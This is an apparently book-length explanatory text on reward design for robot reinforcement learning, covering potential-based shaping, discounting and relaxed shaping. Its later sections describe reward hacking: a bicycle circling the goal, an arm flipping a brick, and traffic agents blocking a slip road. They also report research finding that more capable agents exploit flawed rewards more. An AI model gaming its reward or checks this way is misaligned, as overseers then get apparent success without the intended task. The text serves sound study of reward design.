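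*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021) tested reward machines on a simulated arm with an overhead camera. Each action was a complete pick or place at a chosen point in the image, so stacking one block on another took only two actions. Hard-coded detectors reported facts such as whether a block was in the gripper. The researchers built the reward machine from demonstrations.

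Their rewards came from potential-based shaping and were zero for every correct move and negative for every other move. In the two-block task, with γ = 0.7, a failed pick received a reward of −0.147. Once the arm held a block, each action that kept hold of it received −0.21, and putting it back on the table received about −0.36. In the brick experiment, by contrast, the arm gained reward by holding on to the brick.

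One experiment compared four learners that all received a success reward and could use the same demonstrations. One had nothing else, one also received shaping rewards, one received the stage of the task as an extra input, and one had both additions. With two identical red blocks, shaping alone did not produce a good policy because the learner had difficulty recognising the stage from the image. It gave similar scores to picking and placing, and sometimes tried to pick up a second block while already holding one. Shaping alone was enough when one block was larger than the other, or when the simulator changed the blocks' colour after a grasp.

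On a longer task, placing three coloured blocks in their own bins, the learner with both shaping and the stage input reached a good success rate after 2,000 training steps. The learner with shaping alone took 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable rate, and the learner with only the stage input never learned a good policy. The stage of each task was visible in the current state, so the improvement did not come from remembering past events. These results support giving the policy the stage as an input, but they don't test the main reason for using a reward machine, which is to reward a stage that the current state doesn't show.

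### When the reward is right but too far away

A robot may learn nothing even from a reward that accurately reflects the intended task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal T steps away, one wasted step lowers its discounted value from γᵀ to γᵀ⁺¹, a loss of (1 − γ)γᵀ. At γ = 0.99, that loss is about 0.009 when the goal is 15 steps away, 0.002 at 150 steps and less than a millionth at 1,000. The robot has to detect this difference amid all the other variation in returns.

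Raising γ to 0.999 increases the loss from one wasted step to about 0.0004 when the reward is 1,000 steps away, but reduces it from 0.009 to 0.001 when the reward is 15 steps away. An undiscounted step penalty avoids this trade-off because one wasted step always lowers the return by 1. Over 1,000 steps, however, that is a thousandth of a return that may vary by hundreds.

The distant outcome also carries less information about the early action. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) gives the example of moving three objects to their places. The robot can move them in up to six orders, all ending in the same arrangement, so the final scene reveals little about which object it should pick up first. Later actions can also hide earlier ones, as when a robot corrects a mistake.

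To measure the effect, they trained policies on recorded behaviour with goals at various distances. At test time, an ideal planner gave every policy the same sequence of nearby goals, so no policy had to look far ahead. Training on distant goals made policies that learned by imitation much worse at reaching even these nearby goals. It harmed policies trained by reinforcement learning less, to a degree that depended on the method. It also made the policies' actions depend less on the goal and more on the current state.

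More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard algorithms on up to a billion recorded steps for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, with a reward only for reaching the goal. The recordings covered the necessary movements well, so the robots did not have to discover them by chance. None of the algorithms solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Larger networks helped somewhat on some tasks, but not enough to solve them all.

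Part of the explanation is that many algorithms learn to predict returns by adjusting the prediction for each state to match the prediction for the next one. An error near the goal therefore spreads backwards, and each step adds new errors. Park and colleagues isolated this effect in a toy task, a combination lock with hundreds or thousands of positions, where one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start and every step gives a reward of -1. An algorithm that passed its predictions back one step at a time had much larger errors than one that passed them back 64 steps at a time, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. The errors were largest at the positions furthest from the end.

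The same remedy helped in the robot tasks. Passing predictions back over several steps improved results on many of them. On the eight-cube task, splitting the policy into one part that chose intermediate goals and another that reached them turned complete failure into some success. *Reversal Q-Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 50 simulated manipulation tasks, where removing this kind of shortcut led to complete failure on some. Park and colleagues designed a method to shorten both the predictions and the policy's task. It was the only method to make real progress on all four of their tasks, but it did not master them all.

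## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward for finishing the stack may come too late for the robot to learn from, but a reward for holding the brick may be worth more than finishing the stack. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping reward that gives early guidance without changing which policies are best.

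It starts from a *potential function* Φ, which gives every state a score. A robot that moves from state s to state s′ receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its task reward, where γ is the same discount factor that training uses for the return. Moving to a state with a clearly higher score earns a reward, and moving back costs about as much. Φ can be any bounded function of the state. A designer might base it on the distance to a target or on the stages of the task, and some recent methods obtain it from a network that estimates progress from video.

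If F has this form, the shaped task has the same best policies as the original, whatever the task's physics or task reward. This property is called *policy invariance*. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policies in at least one task. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know something about that task to be sure. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping, such as a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles, to rewards without this form.

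### Why the shaping rewards cancel out

The proof that this form is safe takes only a few lines. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every other potential between the first state and the last. After n steps, all that remains is

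γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). The robot can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount. This leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged, including the order of the bad ones.

The argument works from any later state too. The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With shaping it becomes

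Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The difference depends on the state but not on the action. Whichever action had the highest Q-value in that state still has it.

### The brick example with and without the discount

Suppose γ is 0.99, and the potential is 0.25 while the arm holds the brick and 0 when the brick is free or stacked. Stacking the brick ends the episode. Grasping it gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.2475, and each further step of holding it gives 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.0025. If the arm never lets go, these small penalties, discounted to the moment of the grasp, add up to −0.2475, so the total shaping reward for grasping the brick and holding it forever is zero.

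Dropping the brick gives a shaping reward of −0.25, at least one step after the grasp. If the arm drops it on the next step, the discounted value is −0.2475, and the total shaping reward is again zero. Stacking the brick also gives a shaping reward of −0.25, because the potential returns to zero, but it earns the task reward as well.

A programmer might well leave out the γ in F because it looks like a detail, and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. The robot then gains 0.25 for grasping the brick and loses only 0.2475, after discounting, for dropping it, so it gains 0.0025 from each loop of grasping and dropping. The table compares both versions with a direct reward of 0.25 for every step that leaves the brick in the gripper. The totals are discounted to the moment of the grasp and exclude the task reward.

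| Behaviour | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.25 per step of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp and hold for ever | 0 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Grasp and drop once | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Grasp and drop over and over | 0 | 0.126 | 12.6 |
| Grasp and stack 15 steps later | 0 | 0.035 | 3.5 |

When γ is missing, the robot gains reward by looping, but it gains more by holding. Every figure in the last column is 100 times the figure to its left. In general, leaving out γ is equivalent to giving the robot a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every step it spends in a state. At γ = 0.99, this is a hundredth of the potential.

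This small reward can change the best policy when the task reward is small. If the reward for stacking is 1, stacking after 15 steps is worth 0.86 + 0.035, far more than the 0.25 for holding. If it is only 0.2, stacking is worth about 0.21, so holding the brick for ever is better. With γ in place, stacking is the best policy in both cases, while under the direct reward holding is best in both.

### Episodes that end

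Real training episodes end, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish. The robot can influence the final state, unlike the starting state. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit the remedy to Grześ (2017), who set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, regardless of the robot's state or the episode's length.

The brick example shows what can go wrong without this rule. Suppose the arm has one step left and is holding the brick above its place. If it lets go, it will complete the stack with probability p. The reward is 1 for completing the stack and 0 otherwise. Without shaping, the expected reward is p for letting go and 0 for holding on, so the arm should always let go.

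If the shaping reward is added and the potential of a held brick stays at 0.25 when time runs out, holding on earns −0.0025, while letting go earns p − 0.25 on average. The best policy is then to hold the brick until the episode ends whenever p is below 0.2475. If the final potential is set to zero instead, holding on earns −0.25, so letting go is again better for any p above zero.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts short. However, some learning algorithms treat a timeout as an interruption and add a prediction of the rewards that would have followed. For these algorithms the return doesn't stop at the timeout, so the potential should keep its ordinary value there.

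### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for instance because a better estimate of progress becomes available. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that policy invariance survives if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the robot is in the two states. The terms still cancel, because each step subtracts exactly the score that the previous step added.

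Code can easily break this. Suppose the potential of a held brick falls from 0.25 to 0.10 between the grasp and the drop. A program that looks up both potentials in the newest version of Φ adds 0.2475 to the arm's reward for the grasp and subtracts only 0.10 for the drop. The arm gains about 0.15 without making any progress.

The theory is less settled when the potential and the learner change together. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of such methods. It describes the relationship between the guidance's rate of change and the learner's stability as unresolved.

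### Advice about particular actions

A potential can also score an action in a given state, such as closing the fingers now. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the robot's next action. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced this version in 2003, with an important condition, according to Forbes and colleagues.

The condition is needed because the shift in Q-values is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose closing the fingers is worth 0.6 and opening them 0.5, and the designer advises closing with a potential of 0.3. The shaped values are then 0.3 for closing and 0.5 for opening, so an arm that picks the action with the higher shaped value opens them, against the advice. It has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares the actions.

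Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) combined advice of this kind with potentials that change over time, in a method that was supposed to make almost any shaping reward safe. Behboudian and colleagues (2022) found that the method protects only the first action of an episode, and that later actions can be worse than the best ones under the original reward. Their own method keeps the shaping reward as it is but multiplies its contribution by a coefficient that falls in equal steps from 1 to 0, so the last part of training uses the task reward alone. The robot loses guidance it still needs if the coefficient falls too early, and has little time to unlearn bad habits if it falls too late.

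In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, to test several methods that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The added reward was a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Neither the fading method nor two potential-based conversions of the bonus did better than the raw bonus, which has no such guarantee.

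One of the conversions gives the bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Discounting means each deduction must be larger than the bonus it cancels. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from 1,000 steps earlier requires a penalty of about 23,000, which may help explain why the method works poorly for long episodes.

Forbes and colleagues then tried a more selective correction, which changes the bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look best or a best action look worse. This outperformed the raw bonus. The resulting reward doesn't have the potential-based form. That is consistent with the converse from 1999, because the correction uses information about what each action is worth in this task. The ideal version needs the true values of the actions, but a learning agent has only its own estimates.

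### Limits of the guarantee

Policy invariance stops the shaping reward from changing the best policy, but it doesn't correct errors in the task reward. If the designer defines success by the height of the brick's bottom face, as Popov and colleagues did for the grasp, turning the brick over still counts as success after shaping. The same faulty measurement does less harm in the potential Φ. An arm that flips the brick and leaves it there gets an early shaping reward and then gradually loses it, so a mistake in Φ can slow learning without changing which policy is best.

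The guarantee is also about which policies are best in the end, but a robot follows other policies during training. In the brick example, an arm that grasps and holds the brick is still ahead by about 0.15 after 50 steps and by about 0.06 after 150. Only a learner that accounts for all the later penalties will value holding at zero. Until it does, it may favour holding, much as it would under an ordinary reward for the grasp.

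The example also does not guide the arm from the grasp to the stack, because the potential is 0.25 throughout. The theorem allows a potential that rises as the brick nears its place, but the designer has to come up with one.

### How much faster learning becomes

Ng and colleagues suggested an ideal potential, the *optimal value* of each state, V\*(s), which is the return the best policy would collect from there. With that potential, every best action earns a shaped reward of zero on average and every other action earns less, so the robot can tell which actions are best by looking one step ahead.

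With this shaping, a wasted step earns −(1 − γ)γᵀ when a reward of 1 is T steps away. That is the same small loss as without shaping, but the robot receives it immediately instead of having to detect it in the return. Jeon and colleagues point out that a good enough potential allows a much lower discount factor. They cite Westenbroek and colleagues, who trained directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero and had to raise it when the estimate of the values was poor.

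However, V\* is more or less the solution to the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of V\*, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, and updates it as the estimate improves. The paper proves that learning with a table of values converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The final Q-values then differ from the original ones by an amount that depends only on the state, so the best actions are the same.

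They tested the method on 40 Atari video games for 10 million steps each, with five runs per setting, and it sped up training overall. An η of about 2 worked best across the games, but the proof only covers values up to about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, and this upper limit can't exceed 1 at any discount factor. The speed-up is therefore an experimental result without a matching guarantee of convergence.

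Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent V\* as its potential in the simple task of crossing a 25-by-25 grid. When all its Q-values started at 0.01, it learned the route quickly. When they started at −1 or at 1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. If the Q-values start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. If they start at −1, even a wrong move turns out better than estimated, and the agent may keep repeating it.

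The initial values matter because, as Wiewiora showed in 2003, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to adding Φ to the initial Q-values and then learning without shaping. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about each state's value, which experience then corrects, and it helps only if it fits the agent's other initial values.

Müller and Kudenko correct a poor fit by adding a constant offset c to the potential of every non-final state. This changes each shaped reward by (γ − 1)c, except on the step that ends the episode, and keeps the preferences between states the same. In a second grid experiment with a reward only at the goal, the agent found the best route within 250,000 steps when the offset matched its initial Q-values, but did not improve with the other offsets they tried.

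The offset caused problems when every step gave a reward of −1. If the Q-values start at zero, the formula gives an offset of −20 at the discount factor used, 0.95. Many potentials are then strongly negative, and resetting them to zero at the end of an episode gives the agent a large reward, even if it has merely run out of time. The agent learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to places where earlier episodes had timed out and did not learn the task within the training budget.

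They also tried offsets with neural networks on two small control problems. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only two of the offsets led to reliable solutions, and the one that cancelled the penalty for each step produced the best policies. In Cart Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the choice of offset determined whether shaping sped up learning or ruined it. Both problems are much easier than robot manipulation.

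#### Small steps forward

A robot that takes many commands a second runs into another problem. If the potential is positive and rises by only a small amount δ in one step, the shaping reward is negative whenever

δ < Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ

Suppose the potential rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carries the brick to its place. If that takes 15 steps, the first step earns about +0.014. If it takes 150 steps, the first step earns about −0.0009, even though the arm is doing what it should. The penalty grows slightly in later steps. These penalties don't change the best policy, since standing still is penalised more than moving forward, but an untrained robot may take a while to learn that.

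Jeon and colleagues ran into this kind of instability when they trained a simulated humanoid to run, sending it 100 commands a second. They solved it by leaving γ out of the shaping reward, and acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance. Their training still used a discount of 0.99, so by the arithmetic of the brick table, and ignoring how episodes end, they in effect rewarded the robot with a hundredth of the potential at each step.

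They compared three conditions, with ten training runs each. One had a basic reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for effort, jerky movement and falling. The other two also had rewards for an upright torso, a height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs, one with these added directly and the other in potential-based form. They scored all three on the basic reward alone.

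The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and performed slightly better by the end. Its clearer benefit was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for the direct version and 2.0 without shaping. Robots without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected these problems.

The direct rewards influenced the final behaviour more than the potential-based ones did. Robots trained with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target height in the shaping reward, while those trained with the potential-based version averaged 0.639 metres. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value, performance with the potential-based version barely dropped. A heavily weighted direct reward for staying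 upright made performance much worse, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

The theory predicts this robustness. At its normal weight, the potential-based version amounted to a direct reward 100 to 500 times weaker than the ones it was competing with, and even a tenfold increase left it weak. The experiment is good evidence that potential-based shaping saves time on tuning reward weights. It is much weaker evidence about tasks with sparse rewards, because the humanoid's basic reward was dense.

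### Guaranteeing only where the system ends up

Someone who wants one brick stacked on another may not care exactly how the arm gets it there. Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, therefore allow stronger shaping rewards, requiring only that the best policy under the shaped reward lead to the same final outcome as the best policy under the original reward.

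Their definition starts from the *optimal final volume*, the smallest set of states that the system is certain to stay in from some moment on if the robot follows a best policy. For the brick task, this could be the set of states with one brick standing on the other. A shaping reward is *final-volume-preserving* if the final volume of the shaped task lies inside that of the original task. Every potential-based reward has this property, and so do many others.

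For a task that pays 1 on every step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they give a simple recipe. The shaped reward must still be 1 at the goal, and can be anything elsewhere as long as it never exceeds some ceiling Δ below 1. The final volume is then safe if the discount factor is high enough. In the worst case this means

γ^(t₀ − 1) > Δ

where t₀ is the number of steps after which the original best policy is sure to be at the goal. The inequality has the same form as γᵏ > 0.25, the condition under which stacking a brick was worth more than holding it. Popov and colleagues' full composite reward, which pays at most 0.5 before the stack and 1 after it, also fits the recipe.

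The arm must keep receiving reward at every step it stays at the goal. If the episode ended there with a single reward of 1, the arm could get a discounted return of 5 at γ = 0.9 by waiting just outside the goal forever and collecting 0.5 per step.

#### The pushing and pick-and-place experiments

Schubert and colleagues built their shaping reward from a rough plan, a list of states leading to the goal. Before the goal, the reward is

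½ × (k + 1)/L × exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here L is the number of states in the plan, k is the index, counting from zero, of the planned state nearest to the current one, and d is the distance between the two. The constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the robot moves away from the plan. The reward rises as the robot advances along the plan and as it gets closer to the planned states, and never exceeds one half.

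In the main experiment, a simulated spherical tool had to push a box to within 0.1 units of a target on a table 3 units wide. The tool moved at random on 10% of steps. The plan came from a model without this noise, so the robot could not simply follow it. The experiment compared 40 agents trained with the new reward, 40 with a potential-based reward and 40 with no shaping. An agent counted as successful if its average final distance over 30 test episodes was below 0.1 units.

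With the new reward, some agents succeeded after about 300 training episodes, or 45,000 steps. No agent in the other two groups had succeeded after 1,500 episodes. Results were similar on four pushing tasks and two pick-and-place tasks, and with a different learning algorithm. On an easier pushing task, most agents succeeded with the new reward, while one in 40 did with the potential-based reward.

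The comparison was reasonably fair to potential-based shaping. Schubert and colleagues tried several potentials, including one based only on the distance between box and target, and scaled up their chosen potential by a factor of 50. But they don't report trying a constant offset, which made a large difference in Müller and Kudenko's later experiments. A better-adjusted potential might therefore have narrowed the gap.

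They explain the result by the same cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe. If an agent reaches a promising state and stays there, later penalties cancel the reward it received on arrival, so the return from the start doesn't reflect that it went in the right direction. A final-volume-preserving reward continues while the agent stays in the promising state, which raises the value of the actions that led there. The same kind of continuing reward can lead an arm to hold a brick forever, and the condition on γ is meant to keep that reward smaller than the value of the goal.

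The experiments did not meet the worst-case form of that condition. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a ceiling of 0.5, that form covers only goals within about six steps, in which the tool can move at most 0.6 units. Schubert and colleagues also prove a milder condition for rewards that rise along a path the robot can follow to the goal. If every step can increase the reward, any discount factor satisfies this condition. For a task like pushing, the guarantee then depends on whether the plan provides such a path.

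#### What the weaker guarantee gives up

The best policy under the new reward may take a different route from the original best policy, and may take longer. If an arm has to scan a label before it stacks a block, a guarantee about the block's final position doesn't ensure that the arm scans the label. The method also needs a task with a goal to reach and stay in, so it is of little use for humanoid running. With random disturbances, a best policy may have a tiny chance of being in almost any state, and the strict definition then includes every state. Schubert and colleagues treat such chances as zero in practice.

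They also warn that a plan that is wrong overall gives no useful guidance and may mislead the robot. In a follow-up paper, *Learning to Execute*, Schubert, Driess and colleagues trained a single policy to follow many different plans in simulated pushing and obstacle tasks. They state that a fully trained agent will reach its goal even if the plan is wrong. Both statements can be true because, with a high enough discount factor, the best policy still reaches the goal when the plan is bad, but the robot may spend so long following the plan that it never becomes fully trained.

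## How a shaped reward comes to favour the wrong behaviour

Many shaping rewards come with no guarantee about the best policy or the final outcome. Under such a reward, the wrong behaviour may earn more than the intended one, so even a perfect learner would choose it. Or the wrong behaviour may earn less but be much easier to find, so a real learner settles on it. The same mistake in the reward can have either effect, depending on the reward amounts and the discount factor.

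### Progress that pays again and again

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task. At each step, the program received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast each was changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average, the bicycle fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

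Randløv and Alstrøm also wanted the bicycle to reach the goal, so they rewarded it for moving closer. They set no penalty for riding away, and the bicycle learned to ride in circles. It collected reward on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and lost none on the part where it rode away.

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) describes the bicycle as circling the goal. A circle centred exactly on the goal would have earned no reward, because the bicycle would never have got closer to it.

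Suppose the bicycle covers one metre per step and earns 1 for every metre it gains on the goal, with no penalty for moving away. A lap of a circle 5 metres across is about 16 metres long and gains 5 metres, so circling earns about 0.32 per step for as long as it continues. Riding straight earns 1 per step but stops at the goal. Without discounting, circling always earns more in the end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it earns more only if the goal is less than about 40 steps away, and with γ = 0.999, less than about 385. Giving more weight to future rewards therefore favours circling, unless reaching the goal earns a large reward of its own.

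The same thing can happen with any event that the robot can repeat. Forbes and colleagues describe a soccer-playing robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. They also describe agents that received a bonus for visiting places where they could not predict what would happen next. Such a bonus normally runs out as the agent learns, but the agents could never learn to predict a screen showing random images, so they kept receiving the bonus and kept watching.

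Potential-based shaping stops an agent from gaining reward by going round a loop, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Mirchandani and colleagues use a different safeguard for simulated agents that follow written instructions, such as to put a ball next to a key. Their agents earn a bonus for completing simpler instructions on the way, such as going to the ball, but can earn each bonus only once per episode.

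### Partial success that pays more than finishing

If a finished stack keeps earning 1 per step, a discount factor near 1 makes stacking more attractive than holding the brick. But many tasks end when the robot succeeds. Suppose holding the brick pays 0.25 per step for ever, while finishing takes 15 unpaid steps, pays a bonus B once and ends the episode. Finishing is better only if

γ¹⁵B > 0.25 / (1 − γ)

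| Discount factor γ | Return from holding for ever | Bonus needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 35.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 12.1 |
| 0.9375 | 4 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 29.1 |
| 0.999 | 250 | 254 |

Raising γ reduces the loss from waiting 15 steps for the bonus, but it also increases the value of all the future steps of holding. In this example, the required bonus is lowest at γ = 0.9375, where the effective horizon is 16 steps. Above that value, the increased return from holding outweighs the reduced loss from waiting, so the required bonus rises.

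A designer who sees the arm holding the brick might therefore raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to give the final reward more weight. With a bonus of 50, this would turn a reward that favours finishing into one that favours holding.

The risk of failure raises the required bonus further. If only half the attempts succeed and a failed attempt earns nothing more, the bonus at γ = 0.99 must exceed 58. Early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, no reasonable bonus would be enough.

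A time limit helps because it caps how long the arm can collect the holding reward. With 150 steps left, holding can earn at most 37.5, whatever the discount factor. But for algorithms that treat a timeout as an interruption, the required bonus at γ = 0.999 is still about 254.

A one-time reward for the grasp would avoid the conflict, since the arm keeps it whether or not it goes on to stack. But a one-time reward for something the task doesn't need could still make a detour worthwhile. To keep the best policy unchanged, Mirchandani and colleagues subtract the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, when an attempt succeeds. An agent that stops before finishing still keeps its bonus, which is a smaller version of the original problem. If finishing takes another 15 steps at γ = 0.99, the bonus has to be less than 0.86 times the success reward for finishing to be the better choice.

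### A distance with a dead end

A robot whose reward rises as it gets closer to its goal may have to move away from the goal before it can reach it. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) includes a small example in which an agent moves along a warped circular track. Each attempt lasts five steps, and its reward depends only on where it ends. An attempt that ends close enough to the goal earns 1, and any other attempt earns minus the remaining straight-line distance to the goal.

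Reaching the goal still earns the most reward, so the best policy is the intended one. But at one point on the track, a small move in either direction increases the distance to the goal. An algorithm that improves the policy a little at a time learns to go to this point and stay there.

The same problem appeared in two mazes, one with a point moving in two dimensions and the other with a simulated four-legged robot. The standard algorithm PPO never reached the goal with the distance reward, and two methods that learned from a success-only reward rarely reached it. Neither reward was therefore much use for learning the task, though the distance reward described it no worse than the success reward did.

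Their remedy compares two attempts with the same start and goal. Each attempt treats the other's end point as a place to avoid. If it misses the goal, its reward is

min(0, distance to the other end point − distance to the goal)

If both attempts end in a dead end 2 units from the goal, each earns −2. An attempt that ends 3 units from the goal but 4 units from the dead end earns 0, even though it is further from the goal. Training mostly excludes the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless it reached the goal. With this change, PPO found the goal in all five runs on each maze. The method requires two attempts to start from the same state, which is easy in simulation but harder with a real table.

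In these experiments, the reward depended only on the end of the attempt. If the robot instead loses reward at every step for its distance from the goal, a dead end may become the best place to stay, as it was for the arm stuck behind an obstacle under the classic control objective. In that case, a better exploration method would not help.

### Terms with the wrong weights

A reward can contain all the right terms and still favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a robot arm needs 150 steps to build a stack and receives a reward of 1 for success. To discourage wasteful movement, the designer adds a penalty of 0.003 for every step in which the arm moves.

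At γ = 0.99, the success reward of 1 is worth only 0.22 at the start of the episode, while the small penalties for moving, also discounted, add up to 0.23. Standing still incurs no penalty, so it is the best policy. With a penalty of 0.002, a reliable arm should move, but one that succeeds in fewer than about 70% of its attempts would still get a higher return by standing still. An arm that starts untrained will stay below that rate for a long time.

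Raising the discount factor γ helps in this case. At γ = 0.999, the penalty can be as high as about 0.006 per step before the reward favours the wrong behaviour, compared with 0.0028 at γ = 0.99. But the same change increased the bonus needed to stop an arm from holding a brick, so no discount factor is safe for every reward.

The balance also depends on how long the task takes. A penalty that works when the arm needs 50 steps may stop it from moving at all when it needs 150. Shaping terms can also compete with the task. When Jeon and colleagues gave a large weight to keeping the torso upright, their simulated humanoid ran worse.

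### A quantity measured at the wrong point

The arm earned its lifting reward by flipping the brick because the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. In ordinary handling, that face is high only when the brick is in the air, so the measurement would look correct in most tests. But training puts the brick in positions the designer did not think to test.

Flipping the brick may be the best policy even for an arm that has learned to lift it properly. Suppose flipping takes 10 steps, lifting takes 40, and raising the bottom face gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, flipping has a return of 0.90 and lifting only 0.67. Better training would then make the arm more likely to flip the brick.

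A similar error can occur when the reward depends only on what a sensor can see. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter. The robot could score well by putting things in the wrong cabinets or under tables.

### A stage credited without its prerequisites

Suppose an arm has to put a part into an open box and then close the lid. The designer gives a reward of 1 when the lid closes, assuming the part is already inside, but the arm can earn the same reward by closing an empty box. If closing the empty box takes 20 steps and packing it first brings the total to 60, the discounted rewards are 0.82 and 0.55 at γ = 0.99. Skipping the part also avoids the risk of dropping it.

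A reward for moving the gripper away from a finished tower has the same weakness if the designer doesn't require the tower to be finished. The arm then earns the reward from the first step by staying away from the blocks, and loses it when it reaches for one.

In both cases, designers can add a direct check to the reward for the missing condition, which is that the part is in the box or the blocks are in their places. If the earlier stage leaves no visible trace, as with scanning a label, the check must use a record of past events.

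### From three kinds of error to a formal definition

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides reward misspecification into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* error, the reward uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as the height of an object's bottom face to represent whether a robot has lifted it. In a *scope* error, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, such as when it counts only the clutter that a cleaning robot's camera can see.

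These kinds describe how a reward fails as a measurement. They fit less well when the problem is how often a reward is available or whether it continues after success. For example, one could describe the bicycle's missing penalty as a weight of zero on riding away, but that leaves out how riding in a loop let the agent collect the reward repeatedly.

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. They varied the size of the agents' networks, the length of training, the precision of their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned more under the written reward and less under the true one. In one traffic simulation, the written reward was the cars' average speed, while the true objective was a short average journey time. Agents with larger networks learned to block a slip road, which kept traffic on the main road fast but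 left cars waiting on the slip road. Some of these changes in behaviour came suddenly as capability increased, so a weaker agent's good behaviour was poor evidence that a stronger one would behave well.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a formal definition in the same year. Let J be the expected true return of a policy and Ĵ its expected return under the written reward, or *proxy*. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

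Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

Switching from one policy to another can increase the return under the written reward (the proxy) while reducing the return under the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

A shaped reward can favour the wrong behaviour even when it has the same best policy as the true reward. Suppose an arm can stack, hold or do nothing in each episode. The true returns are 1, 0 and 0, and the shaped returns are 1, 0.25 and 0, so stacking is best under both. An arm that stacks in 20% of episodes and otherwise does nothing averages 0.20 under both rewards. Switching to always holding raises the average shaped return to 0.25 but lowers the true return to 0.

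Skalse and colleagues found that unhackability is an extremely strong requirement. If the agent can use any policy, including policies that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if the two rank all policies identically, as a task reward and its potential-based version do.

The result follows because a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by how often that pair occurs under the policy. Since policies can choose actions at random, these frequencies can be changed by small amounts. Unless the two rewards rank policies identically or one is constant, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

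Almost every imperfect reward is therefore hackable in this sense, including many that work well. The definition establishes only that hacking is possible, so a designer also needs to know whether training is likely to end in a bad policy.

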